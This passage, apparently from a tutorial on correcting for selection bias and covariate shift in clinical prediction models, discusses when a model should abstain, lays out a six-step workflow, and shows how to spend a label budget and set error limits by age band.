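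The share refused can be much larger in other settings, and an accuracy figure for a model that can refuse means little without it. In the three-band example, the chance of signing up is 35% in the youngest band and lower in the other two, so a selection network with the usual threshold of 50% would refuse everyone. If the health service lowered the threshold to 5%, the network would refuse only the oldest band. Model A's error among the remaining patients would be 8% instead of 24%, but half of all patients would get no prediction, and they may be the ones who need it most.

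Refusing can also be unnecessary. Chauhan and colleagues point out that a model trained only on selected patients may also classify unselected patients correctly, if they fall well on the correct side of its decision boundary. In some settings, the uncorrected model did better on all patients than on the selected ones. No selection network based on the inputs can protect against selection that depends on the label.

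### An order of work

1. Find out what determined selection, from the people who collected the data if possible. If the label or an unrecorded cause may have played a part, plan to collect labels from the people left out, because input weights can't repair this.
2. Obtain unlabelled inputs from the target and look for regions with few or no source examples. The model should make no predictions in an empty region until there are labels from it.
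3. Train an uncorrected model that is as flexible as the data allow, and a weighted version of it. If their predictions on the target inputs barely differ, keep the uncorrected one for now.
4. If they differ, compare a short list of corrections by importance-weighted cross-validation with the control variate. Use the same scoring weights for all of them, and compute the effective sample size. If the two best scores differ by less than about twice the standard error of their difference, treat the comparison as undecided.
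5. Spend most of the budget for target labels on regions that are common in the target and rare in the source. Choose people at random within each region, and keep some labels for the other regions.
6. Compare the results with limits set in advance, and decide region by region whether to deploy.

The fifth step can help more than any correction. Suppose the health service can check the outcomes of 100 patients. If it picks them at random from the whole target and ignores the volunteers, the standard error of model A's error rate is 4.3 points. If it instead picks 80 from the oldest band, adds them to the 20 volunteers there, and relies on the volunteers for the younger bands, the standard error is 2.5 points. The chance of correctly choosing model B over model A then rises to about 98%, from 82% with the weighted volunteers alone. The other 20 labels go to the younger bands, where so few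 can reveal only a large difference between volunteers and other patients.

The limits in the sixth step should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the service accepts an error of at most 25% in any age band, and model B is wrong about 20 of the 100 people checked in the oldest band. The true error could plausibly be as high as 28%, so the service should collect more labels or leave the oldest patients to clinicians.

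The developer should stop deployment in every band if the error measured on the new labels differs from the weighted estimate by more than chance can explain, even if that error is tolerable. Such a gap means that either the weights are wrong or the volunteers differ from other patients in ways the inputs don't record. In both cases, the developer can no longer trust the estimates for the younger bands, which rest almost entirely on volunteers.
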